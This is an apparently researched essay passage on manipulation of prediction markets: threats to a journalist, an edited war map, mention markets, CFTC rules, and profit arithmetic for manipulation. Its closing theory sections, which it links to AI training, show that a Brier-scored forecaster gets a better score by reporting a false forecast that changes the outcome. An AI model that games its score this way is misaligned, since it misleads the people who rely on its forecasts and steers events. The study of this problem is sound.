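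In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how strangers began asking him to correct the report. The first sent a polite email saying that the local council and the ambulance service had since described the object as a fragment of an interceptor. Fabian replied that the army had told him it was a warhead and that the size of the explosion supported this. Asking a journalist to check a fact is not manipulation, even if the person asking has money at stake.

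Someone circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Then a man calling himself Haim sent Fabian messages that counted down the minutes and gave details about Fabian's family. Haim wrote that if Fabian made the bettors lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you".

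Traders bet most of the money after the missile had landed. About $200,000 was at stake at the end of March 10, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Over the next few days, traders bet another $7 million while arguing about the result. (Fabian puts the total wagered at more than $14 million.) These later bets could no longer give anyone a reason to affect the strike, but they did reward changing the evidence about it.

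Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, so a new version of Fabian's report would not have decided the contract by itself, but it might have influenced the vote. Under the rules, "No" won if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours. The army's daily report had not mentioned one.

Fabian told the Post that he had considered giving in. "Do I just change it? Because it doesn't really matter," he remembered thinking. For most readers the difference between a warhead and debris was trivial, and he said he would not normally have followed it up. A record-keeper may have little reason to defend a detail that is worth a lot of money to someone else. Fabian decided that if he gave in once, bettors would make more demands. He left the report unchanged, went to the police and published his account.

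Polymarket condemned the threats, said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and promised to pass their details to the authorities.

### The map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine. In November 2025 Polymarket was using the map to settle a contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. In a statement that did not mention betting, ISW (2025) confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map on the night of November 15–16 and said that staff had removed it before the next day's work began.

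Journalists linked the map change to the contract. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a false Russian advance as the contract settled, and that the advance later disappeared. The article puts the change before 10:48 UTC on November 15, early morning in Washington and many hours before the night that ISW named.

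Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and some stood to profit by up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. A return that large implies a price of about 0.3 cents per contract, lower than the price of the winning Paris bet. The article also reports that ISW removed a researcher's name from its website on November 18. An unnamed source said ISW had fired him, but ISW did not confirm this.

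The Roosevelt Institute goes further, saying a staff member manipulated the map to affect the betting. The timing makes this likely, but nobody has published evidence that whoever made the edit held a contract or took money from someone who did.

The rules of a related contract, on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad by November 30, show why a map that was wrong for only a few hours could be enough to settle a contract. According to Struct, once Russia had captured the whole town, any later loss of control would not count, so the contract, like a daily maximum temperature, could move in only one direction. The rules also named a second map, DeepStateMap, but only as a replacement if ISW's became unavailable. If the rules had required both maps to show the capture, a false edit to one could not have settled the contract.

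ISW now displays a notice while its staff are editing the map and another when the day's version is final. An exchange could wait for the final version, but ISW says it does not consent to anyone using its maps to settle bets.

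## Contracts on what someone will say

The bettors who threatened Fabian wanted him to change how he described an explosion. In a "mention market", traders bet directly on whether a named person will use a certain word or phrase in a speech, a broadcast or an earnings call, where a company's executives discuss its results with analysts. The CFTC also applies the term to contracts on whether someone will attend an event or interact with another person, according to *CFTC Issues Staff Advisory on "Mention Market" Event Contracts* (2026).

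Faking streams or moving the price of bitcoin costs money, but a speaker can decide the outcome of a mention contract for free by saying one word, and can check the odds first.

Once the speaker has said the word, nothing said later can undo it, just as later readings cannot lower a day's maximum temperature. The speaker can therefore make "Yes" win at any moment, but can make "No" win only by avoiding the word until the end. As a speech or call nears its end, the price of "Yes" on an unsaid word should fall towards zero, so people who buy "Yes" just before a late mention make the largest return.

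### The Coinbase call

Near the end of Coinbase's quarterly earnings call on October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the cryptocurrency exchange's chief executive, deliberately said words that people were betting on. According to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability*, nobody had said several of these words by the time the analysts finished their questions. Armstrong told listeners that he had been "a little distracted" because he was following a prediction market on what Coinbase would say. Then, "to make sure we get those in", he listed Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3.

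Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet a total of $84,000 on what would be said on the call. Armstrong's list probably decided only some of those bets, since others would have been on words that speakers had already used or that he left out.

Armstrong later called the episode fun and said it "happened spontaneously" after a colleague posted a link to the odds in a chat, according to DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was ‘Fun’ After Triggering Prediction Markets*. There is no public evidence that either of them had bet. DL News quoted one Kalshi user who called Armstrong "a legend". Roberts (2025), an editor at Fortune, reports that some people worried about the ethics while others just found it funny.

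This was outcome influence, because Armstrong really did say the words, but his motive sets it apart. In the earlier profit condition, n(b − p) − C, his cost C was zero and he could set b, the chance of a "Yes", to 0 or 1. But as far as anyone knows, he held no contracts, so n was also zero and he had no profit to make. He did it because he could see the odds and thought it would be amusing. Position limits and bans on insider trading cannot prevent this, because they apply only to people who trade.

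A trader who holds a bet could also use a speaker who has none, by sending a link like the one in the chat. Suppose that near the end of a call, a contract on a word nobody has said yet is trading at 4 cents. A trader buys 5,000 contracts for $200 and sends the speaker a link to the odds. If one speaker in ten responds by saying the word, the expected payout is $500 and the average profit is $300. The trader has not paid, threatened or lied to anyone, and the speaker may never learn that the sender had a bet.

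### How published odds change what people say

A market's odds can help cause the outcome they predict. Suppose traders put the chance that a mayor will say "potholes" in a budget speech at 70%. The mayor's speechwriter takes this as a sign that residents expect to hear about potholes and adds a paragraph on them. The mayor would probably have said the word anyway, but the new paragraph makes it almost certain.

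Odds can also prevent the outcome they predict. Suppose the mayor had planned to mention potholes, but sees the same 70%, dislikes being predictable, and says "road repairs" throughout the speech instead. The traders who bet on "potholes" judged the mayor's plans correctly but lost because the mayor saw their forecast.

A helpful speaker makes the traders look better informed than they were, and a contrary one makes them look worse. Traders who expect a helpful speaker can raise the price, and it will still be accurate. If the speaker always does the opposite of what the odds suggest, no price stays accurate once the speaker has seen it. Forecasts that change the probability of the events they predict are called performative predictions, and they have their own mathematical theory.

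Armstrong's list doesn't quite fit either pattern. The call was nearly over, so contracts on the unsaid words were presumably cheap, and by saying the words he proved the latest odds wrong. But he seems to have read them out because they were on a list of things people were betting on, and he might have done so whether the contracts cost 5 cents or 50. An exchange can therefore make a word more likely to be said just by offering a contract on it, before anyone has traded.

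Nobody knows how often this happens. Armstrong announced what he was doing, but a speaker who worked the same words into an ordinary answer would leave no sign of having seen the odds. An exchange could measure the effect by listing plausible words for each event, offering contracts on a random half, and comparing how often speakers used the words in each half.

### The White House and the federal inquiry

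The scandal that drew regulators' attention in 2026 involved inside information. In July, regulators revealed that President Trump's longtime teleprompter operator, Gabriel Perez, had used Kalshi to bet on which words the president would or would not say. Kalshi said it had flagged the well-timed bets with its surveillance tools and reported them to the authorities, according to NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (2026).

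Perez left the White House on July 29. Fortune's *Former White House teleprompter operator must turn over more than $100,000* (2026) reports that on August 28 the CFTC announced a settlement requiring him to give up more than $100,000 in profits, pay a $65,000 fine and stop trading for three years. The CFTC said he had used his position in "breach of his duty of trust and confidence" (Orellana Hernandez, *Trump’s Former Teleprompter Operator Must Pay Fine After Gambling Scandal*, 2026). That charge concerns his use of what he knew, so it does not depend on whether he changed any speech.

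NPR reported on August 13 that a federal inquiry into mention markets was under way, citing two people with direct knowledge of it. One of them said the contracts were "potentially very easy to manipulate" and that the CFTC was considering whether some made sense. That person and a former Kalshi employee said Kalshi's own lawyers were worried too. Kalshi and the CFTC declined to comment.

In response, Kalshi removed its mention markets for sports "until further notice". These had let people bet on whether a sportscaster would say words such as "MVP" or "ankle". Kalshi kept its contracts on political events, earnings calls and live television news, including the kinds that Perez and Armstrong had made notorious. Polymarket offered mention markets only on its overseas site, which the CFTC does not regulate.

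On September 22 the CFTC's staff advised exchanges that they would presume mention markets to be susceptible to manipulation. The advisory did not ban the contracts, but it left exchanges to show that their safeguards were adequate. Randall (2026), in *CFTC warns prediction market exchanges on 'mention markets'*, lists four things that staff would consider:

- whether the person who controls the outcome has legal or professional duties that would deter manipulation
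- whether someone else could manipulate the contract by putting pressure on that person
- whether the public can independently verify what the person said or did
- whether the exchange has designed its surveillance and position limits for the risks of that particular contract.

The Coinbase call would do well on some of these tests. Armstrong ran a listed company and had duties to its shareholders, but reading out five words did them no harm, so those duties gave him little reason to hold back. The call was public, so anyone could verify what he said. He made no suspicious trades for surveillance to find. Only the question about pressure from others comes close to what happened, and a link in a chat is a very mild form of pressure.

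The advisory is better suited to people who bet on their own actions. On July 31 the CFTC had settled its first case alleging manipulation in a prediction market, against the former congressman George Santos. The agency found that he had traded a contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading statements online to move its price. Santos had to return $17,569.98 in profits and pay a $17,500 penalty, and he accepted a three-year trading ban. Like Armstrong, he could decide the outcome, but he also held a position, so investigators had trades to find and profits to recover.

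The CFTC went further on November 13, when it ordered Kalshi to halt its contracts on what President Trump would say, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026). Kalshi had listed them by self-certification, which lets an exchange start trading a contract after filing a declaration that the contract follows the rules. CoinLab's *CFTC stays Kalshi contracts on Trump’s words* (2026) reports that the CFTC was reviewing that declaration and the risk of manipulation, and had set a deadline of December 11 for a response.

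Kalshi complied, although its chief executive opposed the order (Washenko, 2026, *CFTC tells Kalshi to stop letting people bet on Trump's speeches*). It planned to halt every contract on what the president might say on a specific date, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Kalshi Halts Bets Based On Trump’s Remarks* (2026). But CBS News reports that Kalshi would still allow some mention markets related to the Trump administration. The deadline had not yet passed in early December 2026.

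### Whether the contracts are worth having

Mention markets could help forecast what officials and companies are about to address. An investor might want to know in advance whether a central banker will bring up a recession or a retailer will talk about tariffs. CBS News says some traders often spend hours studying a person's speech patterns to inform their bets.

Whether a speaker uses a particular word is only a rough sign of what they are discussing. A central banker can discuss a recession at length and call it a "downturn", or say "recession" only to dismiss the idea. Studying speech patterns helps a trader predict which word the speaker will use, but may teach the trader little about policy.

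People who have seen the text of a speech know the most about it, and Perez's case shows what can happen when they trade on it. His bets may well have made the odds more accurate, but the public would have gained only an early hint of words it was about to hear anyway. An early warning of an election result or a storm is much more useful, because people can use it to prepare.

Mention markets can also be defended as harmless fun. Traders who bet on an executive's choice of words may accept that the executive might play along, and some who won on the Coinbase call were delighted. A former employee told NPR that the co-founder Luana Lopes Lara was the strongest advocate of these contracts inside Kalshi. Lopes Lara saw bets on awards shows, reality television and earnings calls as a way to attract people who were not interested in sports. Sports made up more than 80% of Kalshi's trading and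 had brought it more than two dozen lawsuits from states and tribes, so the company had a good commercial reason to offer the contracts, but that does not make the odds more informative.

The stakes are also often small. With $84,000 spread over two exchanges and many words, few people had much to gain from influencing Armstrong. But Perez made more than $100,000, and traders bet millions of dollars on who would attend the 2026 World Cup final, a contract that falls under the CFTC's broader definition. During the broadcast, a sportscaster mistook Matt Damon for Brad Pitt. Several news organisations, including some that Kalshi used as resolution sources, then reported that Pitt was there, so Kalshi paid traders who had bet on Pitt. Those who had correctly bet that he was absent lost $287,866.

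That was an honest mistake, but with this much money at stake, a bettor could have a reason to encourage such a mistake. Speakers could also face the kind of pressure that Fabian did. The CFTC's staff warned in September that bettors could pressure, induce or trick a speaker into saying a word, sometimes without leaving any sign in the market.

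## What the cases share, and which remedies worked

Brian Armstrong could decide a bet by saying one word, while the trader in the *Takers* example would have had to buy more than $1 million of cinema tickets. The table compares these two cases with the Spotify chart, the five-minute bitcoin contracts and the Paris thermometer. The *Takers* column is hypothetical because Congress banned the film contracts before anyone traded them.

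| | Film takings, 2010 | Spotify chart, June 2026 | Bitcoin price, February–August 2026 | Paris thermometer, April 2026 | Coinbase call, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could move the target | Studio and theatre staff, or anyone buying tickets in bulk | Anyone able to fake streams | Anyone able to trade heavily for ten seconds | Anyone able to reach the sensor | Anyone speaking on the call |
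| Route | The quantity | The record of listening | The quantity | The record | The quantity, after the speaker saw the published odds |
| Rough cost | About $1 million | About $5,000 at one cent a stream, but the real price is unknown | About $1,700 a push if the trader loses 0.1% on the bitcoin | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Possible gain before that cost | $17.5 million at the revised position limit | About $65,000 | Up to $8,800 in a cycle with a strong upward push | About $21,000 for one bettor | None known for Armstrong; traders bet $84,000 in total |
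| How people noticed | Opponents warned the CFTC in advance | A trader who stood to lose compared the songs on the chart | Researchers compared betting records with bitcoin trading | Weather enthusiasts and meteorologists saw the jumps | Armstrong announced it |
| What happened next | Congress banned the contracts | Spotify removed the streams after Kalshi had paid | Polymarket began settling on an average price | Police opened an investigation and Polymarket changed stations | No known penalty, but CFTC staff later warned exchanges about such contracts |
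| Strength of evidence | No manipulation to study | Strong that the streams were fake, weak on who paid for them and why | Strong that traders pushed the price, weaker on who they were and what they made | Good for tampering, circumstantial against any bettor | Certain that he did it on purpose, with no sign that he had bet |

### Which features went with trouble

Six features made these contracts attractive to interfere with:

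- One decisive moment. Polymarket settled the bitcoin contract on a single closing price and the Paris contract on the day's highest reading, so a change lasting seconds or minutes was enough.
- A threshold. When a contract pays everything or nothing and the result is close, a small change can be worth the whole payout.
- A single source. Polymarket paid on the airport thermometer without comparing it with its neighbours.
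- One person in control. Nobody could stop Armstrong from saying the words.
- A cheap action. Heating a sensor or faking a stream costs very little compared with a winning long shot.
- A fast payout that nobody can reverse. Kalshi paid on "Earrings" the day before Spotify removed the fake streams.

No case had all six. Counting cases is a poor way to test the list, because almost every event contract has a threshold, for example, and most settle without any known incident. Polymarket has had more than 2,000 daily temperature events, and the best-known suspicions concern only the two in Paris. The best statistical evidence comes from the bitcoin contracts, where late trading rose most when a small push could change the result.

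Some apparent safeguards gave little protection. The bitcoin market is large, but traders could still push the price for a few seconds. Millions of listeners determine the Spotify chart, but anyone with enough bots can add plays. A football score is safer in this respect because an outsider cannot join the game. Reputable sources did not prevent trouble either. Chainlink and Météo-France had no stake in the bets and published their figures promptly, so both would have done well on the criteria that CFTC staff applied to Rentrak in 2010.

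These are also only the cases that somebody caught, and clumsy interference is easier to catch. The jumps in Paris and on the Spotify chart were large enough for outsiders to spot. Someone who warmed the sensor by half a degree when the maximum was close to a rounding boundary, or added a few thousand streams when two songs were almost tied, might have gone unnoticed. This problem affects the bitcoin study less, because Dai and colleagues analysed about 16,000 consecutive contracts instead of starting from a suspicious one, though their method would still miss a push that was small compared with normal trading.

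### What each remedy changes

The trader's expected profit is n(b − p) − C, as before. An exchange can try to lower n (the number of contracts) or b (the chance of winning after interfering), or raise C (the cost of interfering). The remedies below run roughly from best supported to least supported, except that refusing to list a contract comes last because it works differently.

Averaging the settlement figure raises C, because a trader has to push the figure further or for longer. It is the only remedy here with a good before-and-after test, from Polymarket's change to how it settled the bitcoin contracts. Averaging cannot work for bets on whether someone says a particular word.

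Longer contracts lower the average gain from a push, because the result is less often close. But the protection is limited, since traders seem to have eventually pushed the fifteen-minute bitcoin contracts too. A longer contract also helps only if its outcome depends on the whole period. The Spotify contract covered a month but paid if a song led on any one day, so a manipulator had 30 chances.

Delaying the payout lowers b if somebody finds the interference in time. In the Spotify and Paris cases, a few days would have been long enough to discover the interference, but the delay would have helped only if the rules had also let the exchange use corrected figures.

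The exchange would need to catch most attempts. Let v be the chance that it discovers the fraud before paying and refunds everyone's stake. The expected profit is then

(1 − v) × n(b − p) − C.

Suppose one person bought 68,000 contracts on "Earrings" at 5 cents each, spent $5,230 on streams at a cent each, and was certain to win unless caught. If the exchange catches a fraction v of such attempts and refunds the trades, the expected profit is (1 − v) × $64,600 − $5,230, which stays above zero until v reaches 92%. If the exchange paid the other side instead of giving refunds, a manipulator who was caught would also lose the $3,400 stake, but the exchange would still have to catch 87% of attempts to make manipulation unprofitable.

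Waiting ties up honest winners' money and also gives bettors time to pressure whoever keeps the record, as they did with Fabian. An exchange can stop new bets during the wait, but people who already hold contracts still have a reason to press for the outcome they bet on.

Using several sources raises C if a manipulator has to corrupt each one separately. This conclusion rests mostly on arithmetic, since Polymarket responded to the Paris jumps by replacing one thermometer with another instead of combining several. The sources also have to be independent, unlike the linked bitcoin exchanges or the news organisations that all reported that Brad Pitt was at the World Cup final.

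Position limits lower n, the number of contracts a trader can hold. In the "Earrings" example, a scheme needs more than about 5,500 contracts ($5,230 / $0.95) to be profitable. The $25,000 limit in Kalshi's 2024 filing would have allowed over four times that many, and several people could have pooled their accounts. If interference costs nothing, no limit makes it unprofitable. Limits work better when the payout is proportional to the quantity, as in Cantor's film contract, but the ban prevented anyone from testing that design.

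Prosecution adds an expected penalty. If q is the chance of being caught and F is everything the trader then pays, including forfeited profits, the expected profit is

n(b − p) − C − qF.

For George Santos, F was about twice what he had made. With a penalty that size, manipulation is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below 50%. A trading ban, bad publicity or the risk of prison would make the real penalty larger. The Santos and Perez cases show that regulators can recover money from people who trade on a US exchange, but not whether the penalties deter anyone else. Anonymous traders on an offshore exchange face less risk of being penalized.

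Barring people who control an outcome from trading brings their own n to zero, although a friend can still trade for them. In June 2026 Kalshi introduced mandatory employment checks for traders in sensitive markets, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. These checks could help identify a studio employee or a president's teleprompter operator, but not someone who has a network of bots or access to a thermometer.

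If an exchange refuses to list a contract, nobody can hold it there, so nobody can profit from it on that exchange by changing the outcome. But people can bet elsewhere, as they did on films after Congress banned box-office futures. There is no evidence on whether the ban reduced manipulation overall, because nobody had documented any before it.

### The American rules

US exchanges can self-certify a new contract as late as the start of the business day before they list it. The main legal protection is therefore the requirement that contracts not be readily susceptible to manipulation. In March 2026 CFTC staff told exchanges in an advisory that they were the front-line regulators responsible for meeting this requirement. The agency also asked the public for advice on new rules and received about 3,500 comments, roughly 300 of them detailed, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

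The proposal that followed, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on June 12. It concerned a separate power, granted by the Dodd-Frank Act, to prohibit event contracts involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if the CFTC finds them contrary to the public interest. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that, on paper, a 2011 rule had banned these categories outright. The proposal would replace that ban with a review of individual contracts.

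No single factor in the review would be decisive, but several concern market integrity. The CFTC would consider whether a contract carried a particular risk of manipulation and whether its settlement criteria were clear, objective and publicly verifiable. It would ask whether the contract might lead insiders to leak information, or others to "pressure, solicit, or bribe" them for it. It would also consider whether the exchange could police the contract and resolve disputes.

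The proposal treated sports as gaming but distinguished between whole games and single actions. It regarded contracts on final scores, point differentials and a player's statistics over a game as unlikely to be contrary to the public interest. Its reasoning was that no single act decides these results, and that a player who tried to distort them would play unusually enough to be detected. Contracts on one pitch, shot or foul would probably fail the public-interest test because a single player or coach could determine the result. Contracts on referees' decisions, injuries, fights and games below college level would probably fail it too.

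The argument about single actions is sound, but the reasoning about a player's statistics is less convincing. In Ledgerwood and colleagues' example, a basketball player wins his bet if he scores fewer than 20 points. If he has 18 points near the end, he may need to miss only one more shot, and good players miss shots in every game. Surveillance might still detect the bet, but not from the way he played.

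The proposal also covers few of the contracts in the main cases. Congress had already excluded film takings, and the listed activities don't include a music chart, the price of bitcoin, the temperature in Paris or an executive's choice of words. A bet on what a sportscaster says probably isn't covered either, because the CFTC excluded events that happen around a game, such as attendance. The missile and Myrnohrad contracts involved war, which the CFTC considered highly likely to be contrary to the public interest. Exchanges still have to meet the general requirement on manipulation for everything outside the five categories. The September advisory on mention markets was about the risk of manipulation.

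The new review could also be too slow. Under the proposal, the CFTC would have ten days after a contract's listing to open a review and then 90 days to decide. It could ask the exchange to suspend trading in the meantime, but the exchange could refuse. One exchange refused in January 2025, when the CFTC reviewed two sports contracts, and the agency never barred them. A contract on next weekend's game could pay out long before the CFTC decided. If the CFTC banned a contract that was still trading, it expected the exchange to cancel the contract and refund the purchase price and fees.

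The CFTC approved a final rule on December 4, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, reports that the rule keeps the review of individual contracts and the proposal's test for whether a contract involves a listed activity. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

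A less prominent rule, approved in November, may do more to help catch manipulators. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and that new reporting requirements take effect on January 29, 2027. The identity data could make it easier to see when one person has split a bet across several accounts.

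### Catching manipulators or refusing the contract

Some commenters thought surveillance was enough for many contracts. PTG (2026), a trading-industry group, supported the CFTC's treatment of whole-game results and agreed that attempts to manipulate them produce "detectable anomalies". Kalshi's surveillance did catch the teleprompter operator, although for using inside information. The CFTC argued that banning a popular contract may send traders to foreign exchanges with less oversight. The Paris case supports this concern, since Polymarket had not verified the identities of its French users.

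Other commenters wanted exchanges to stop offering certain contracts. According to the trade publication InGame, more than 500 identical or nearly identical comments on the March notice called for a ban on contracts whose outcomes a small group can control or know in advance. InGame notes that exchanges have listed such contracts despite the existing requirement on manipulation. It also reports that CME, which runs some of the largest futures exchanges, objected to mention contracts because the person who decides the outcome could also be trading. The advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar argument about bets on elections and geopolitical events, where candidates and officials are "calling the shots".

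Even the CFTC accepted that contracts on a player's injury or an assassination should probably never trade, because the payout could reward someone for causing harm. So the two sides disagree about how many other contracts deserve the same treatment.

Surveillance works best when the person who interferes also trades, the exchange knows who that person is, and someone can connect the trades to the interference. Armstrong made no known trades, and in the Spotify case neither company held both sets of records. Surveillance also comes too late to protect people outside the market. Refunding bettors would not have undone the threats to Fabian or helped a pilot who relied on a false temperature reading.

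The case for refusing a contract is therefore strongest when one person can decide the result for free and the public gains little from the odds, as in many mention markets. The case is much weaker for the bitcoin contracts, since a change in the settlement rule removed most of the apparent profit from pushing the price. Temperature contracts are worth trying to repair because farmers and energy companies have weather risks to hedge. An exchange could use several stations and wait for the weather service to check their readings before paying.

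## What theory says about a forecaster who can affect the outcome

Exchanges have mostly changed their rules after something went wrong. Economists and computer scientists have also studied the problem in advance, using models in which people who bet on an event can change it. Other models have a single forecaster who earns a score for accuracy, which is closer to how developers train AI systems.

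### Bettors who pull in opposite directions

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, staff who bet on whether a project will meet its deadline also work to make their bets win. Their effort shifts the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure), and each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last.

Suppose two equally cautious employees disagree about a project, with the optimist putting the chance of success at 50% and the pessimist at 10%. The model's market price is then 25 cents. Its equations imply that the optimist works to help the project and the pessimist works to hurt it, each until the cost of a little more effort is proportional to the gap between their own belief and the price. That gap is 25 points for the optimist and 15 for the pessimist. If the cost of effort rises with its square, their efforts are in the ratio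 5 to 3, so three-quarters of the total effort cancels out and the rest helps the project.

With two such traders, their net effort helps the project when the price is below 50 cents and hurts it when the price is above 50 cents. Betting therefore moves the project's chance of success towards 50%, though never past it, and makes the result harder to predict.

### Bettors who decide the result together

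Bettors can also cooperate. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models two people who trade on the outcome of a vote and then vote themselves. The model fits an earlier experiment in which students bet on how many of their classmates would rate an instructor positively.

Alice and Bob each have a private opinion of the instructor. Alice trades first, and Bob may or may not get a chance to trade after her. Both then vote 1 for good or 0 for bad, and the contract pays the average vote, v. An automated market maker pays each trader for bringing the price closer to v. Under one common formula, a trader who changes the price from "old" to "new" earns

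(v − old)² − (v − new)².

The price starts at 0.5. Suppose Alice raises it to 0.75 and intends to vote 1. Bob can go along with her by raising the price to 1 and also voting 1, which earns him (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. Or he can double-cross her by voting 0, which makes the average vote 0.5, and moving the price back to 0.5. That earns him 0.0625 too. If Alice had raised the price to 0.9, Bob would have earned only 0.01 by going along and 0.16 by double-crossing her. So 0.75 is the highest price at which he has no reason to betray her. At that price Alice makes 0.1875, three times as much as Bob, and the market maker pays them both.

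The final price of 1 matches the vote exactly, so the forecast looks perfect. But Bob ignored his own opinion of the instructor, and Alice voted the way she guessed Bob was leaning.

Chakraborty and Das assume that Bob votes honestly if he does not trade. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that he likes the instructor. If he were certain not to trade, she would vote 1 and set the price at 0.875, the average vote she expects. That price would be informative, but because it is above 0.75, Bob would double-cross her if he did trade. Alice does better with the collusive price unless the chance that Bob trades is below about 5%, so even a small risk that the other voter is also a bettor can be enough to spoil the forecast. The effect is this large partly because Alice and Bob each control half of the outcome.

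### Paying for accuracy without rewarding harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for ways to pay for forecasts without giving anyone a reason to cause a bad outcome. Their examples were a market on terrorist attacks, which might encourage an attack, and a company's market on a product launch, which might encourage sabotage.

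*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) analyzes a case in which a manager predicts how long a task will take and a worker can delay it. Suppose each earns 100 points minus the square of the prediction's error in days. If the manager predicts 8 days and the worker could finish in 6, the worker would earn 96 points by finishing early but can earn the full 100 by idling for two days.

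Bacon and colleagues' solution is to reward speed enough to outweigh the gain from delay. If f is the forecast and x is the actual time, one score of their type is

200 + 2fx − f² − 20x.

With a forecast of 8 days, finishing in 6 now earns 112 points and finishing in 8 earns 104. The manager still does best by forecasting the average time they expect, because the speed bonus does not depend on the forecast.

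Shi and colleagues proved that with n forecasters, a scheme that never rewards harm can cost the organiser on the order of n times as much as one that sometimes does. In an ordinary market, traders pay each other, which keeps the organiser's costs down but means that somebody gains if the project fails. If nobody may gain from failure, the organiser has to fund every forecaster's reward for success.

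### Why the Brier rule rewards honesty about a fixed event

A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster who cannot affect an event expects the best score from reporting their true belief. The best known is the quadratic or Brier rule. If the forecast is p, the forecaster loses (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it does not, so a lower score is better. If the event's true probability is q, the expected loss is

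q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures the forecast's error, and q(1 − q) measures the event's uncertainty, which is largest at even odds. When q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the error, so the best forecast is p = q. For an event with a 60% chance, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, while a forecast of 1.0 has one of 0.40.

Most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecaster cannot change q. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

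### When the forecast changes the event

Suppose a popular website forecasts whether a film will top the weekend box office, and some people go to see whichever film they expect to win. The film's chance of winning is

q = 0.3 + 0.5p,

so it is 30% if the site says 0 and 80% if the site says 1. The expected loss becomes

q − 2pq + p² = (0.3 + 0.5p) − 2p(0.3 + 0.5p) + p² = 0.3 − 0.1p.

| Forecast p | Actual chance q | Error (p − q)² | Uncertainty q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
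|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Only 0.6 is a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Yet the site gets a better score by reporting 1.0, which is false because the film's chance of winning is then 80%, not 100%. The false report also raises that chance, which an honest forecast would have left at 60%. The site's score improves because the report adds 0.04 of error but reduces uncertainty by 0.08.

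The site has no stake in the film's success. If the film were less popular, with q = 0.1 + 0.5p, the expected loss would be 0.1 + 0.3p. The self-consistent forecast would be 0.2, but the site would minimize its expected loss by reporting 0, which would make the film more likely to fail. The Brier rule rewards the site for making the result more predictable in either direction, whereas the bettors in Ottaviani and Sørensen's firm made their outcome less predictable.

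### Retraining and optimising lead to different forecasts

If the site forecasts many films like the original one and starts at 0.3, 45% of them win, so it raises the forecast to 0.45. Then 52.5% win, so the next forecast is 0.525, followed by 0.5625 and 0.58125. The distance to 0.6 halves each time. If the site had started at 1.0, its forecast would have fallen to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65. Each time, the site matches its forecast to the latest win rate without accounting for how its previous forecast affected that rate.

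A site that took its own influence into account would go to 1.0 instead. The slope of the expected loss as p rises has two parts:

2(p − q) + 0.5(1 − 2p).

The term 2(p − q) is the slope of the loss with the film's chance held fixed, and retraining stops when it reaches zero. The term 0.5(1 − 2p) comes from the forecast's effect on the film's chance. At a forecast of 0.6, the first term is 0 and the second is −0.1, so retraining stops there even though a higher forecast would lower the loss. The two terms sum to −0.1 at every forecast, so the loss is lowest at a forecast of 1.0.

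Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named these two end points in *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes that results from deploying a model with settings θ.

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the outcomes that this model produced. Retraining on those outcomes returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the outcomes that it would itself produce.

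In symbols, a stable model θ* has the lowest average loss of any model when outcomes are drawn from D(θ*). An optimal model has the lowest average loss when each model θ is scored on outcomes drawn from its own distribution, D(θ). In the film example, 0.6 is stable and 1.0 is optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes do not respond too strongly to the model. For a single Brier-scored forecast, retraining converges if raising the forecast by one point always moves the event's chance by less than one point. They also give an example in which retraining never converges. The event happens if the forecast is below one-half and doesn't happen otherwise, much like the mayor who avoided saying "potholes" because the market expected it. The forecasts therefore alternate between 1 and 0. The optimal forecast is one-half, even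 though anyone who knew the rule could be certain of the result.

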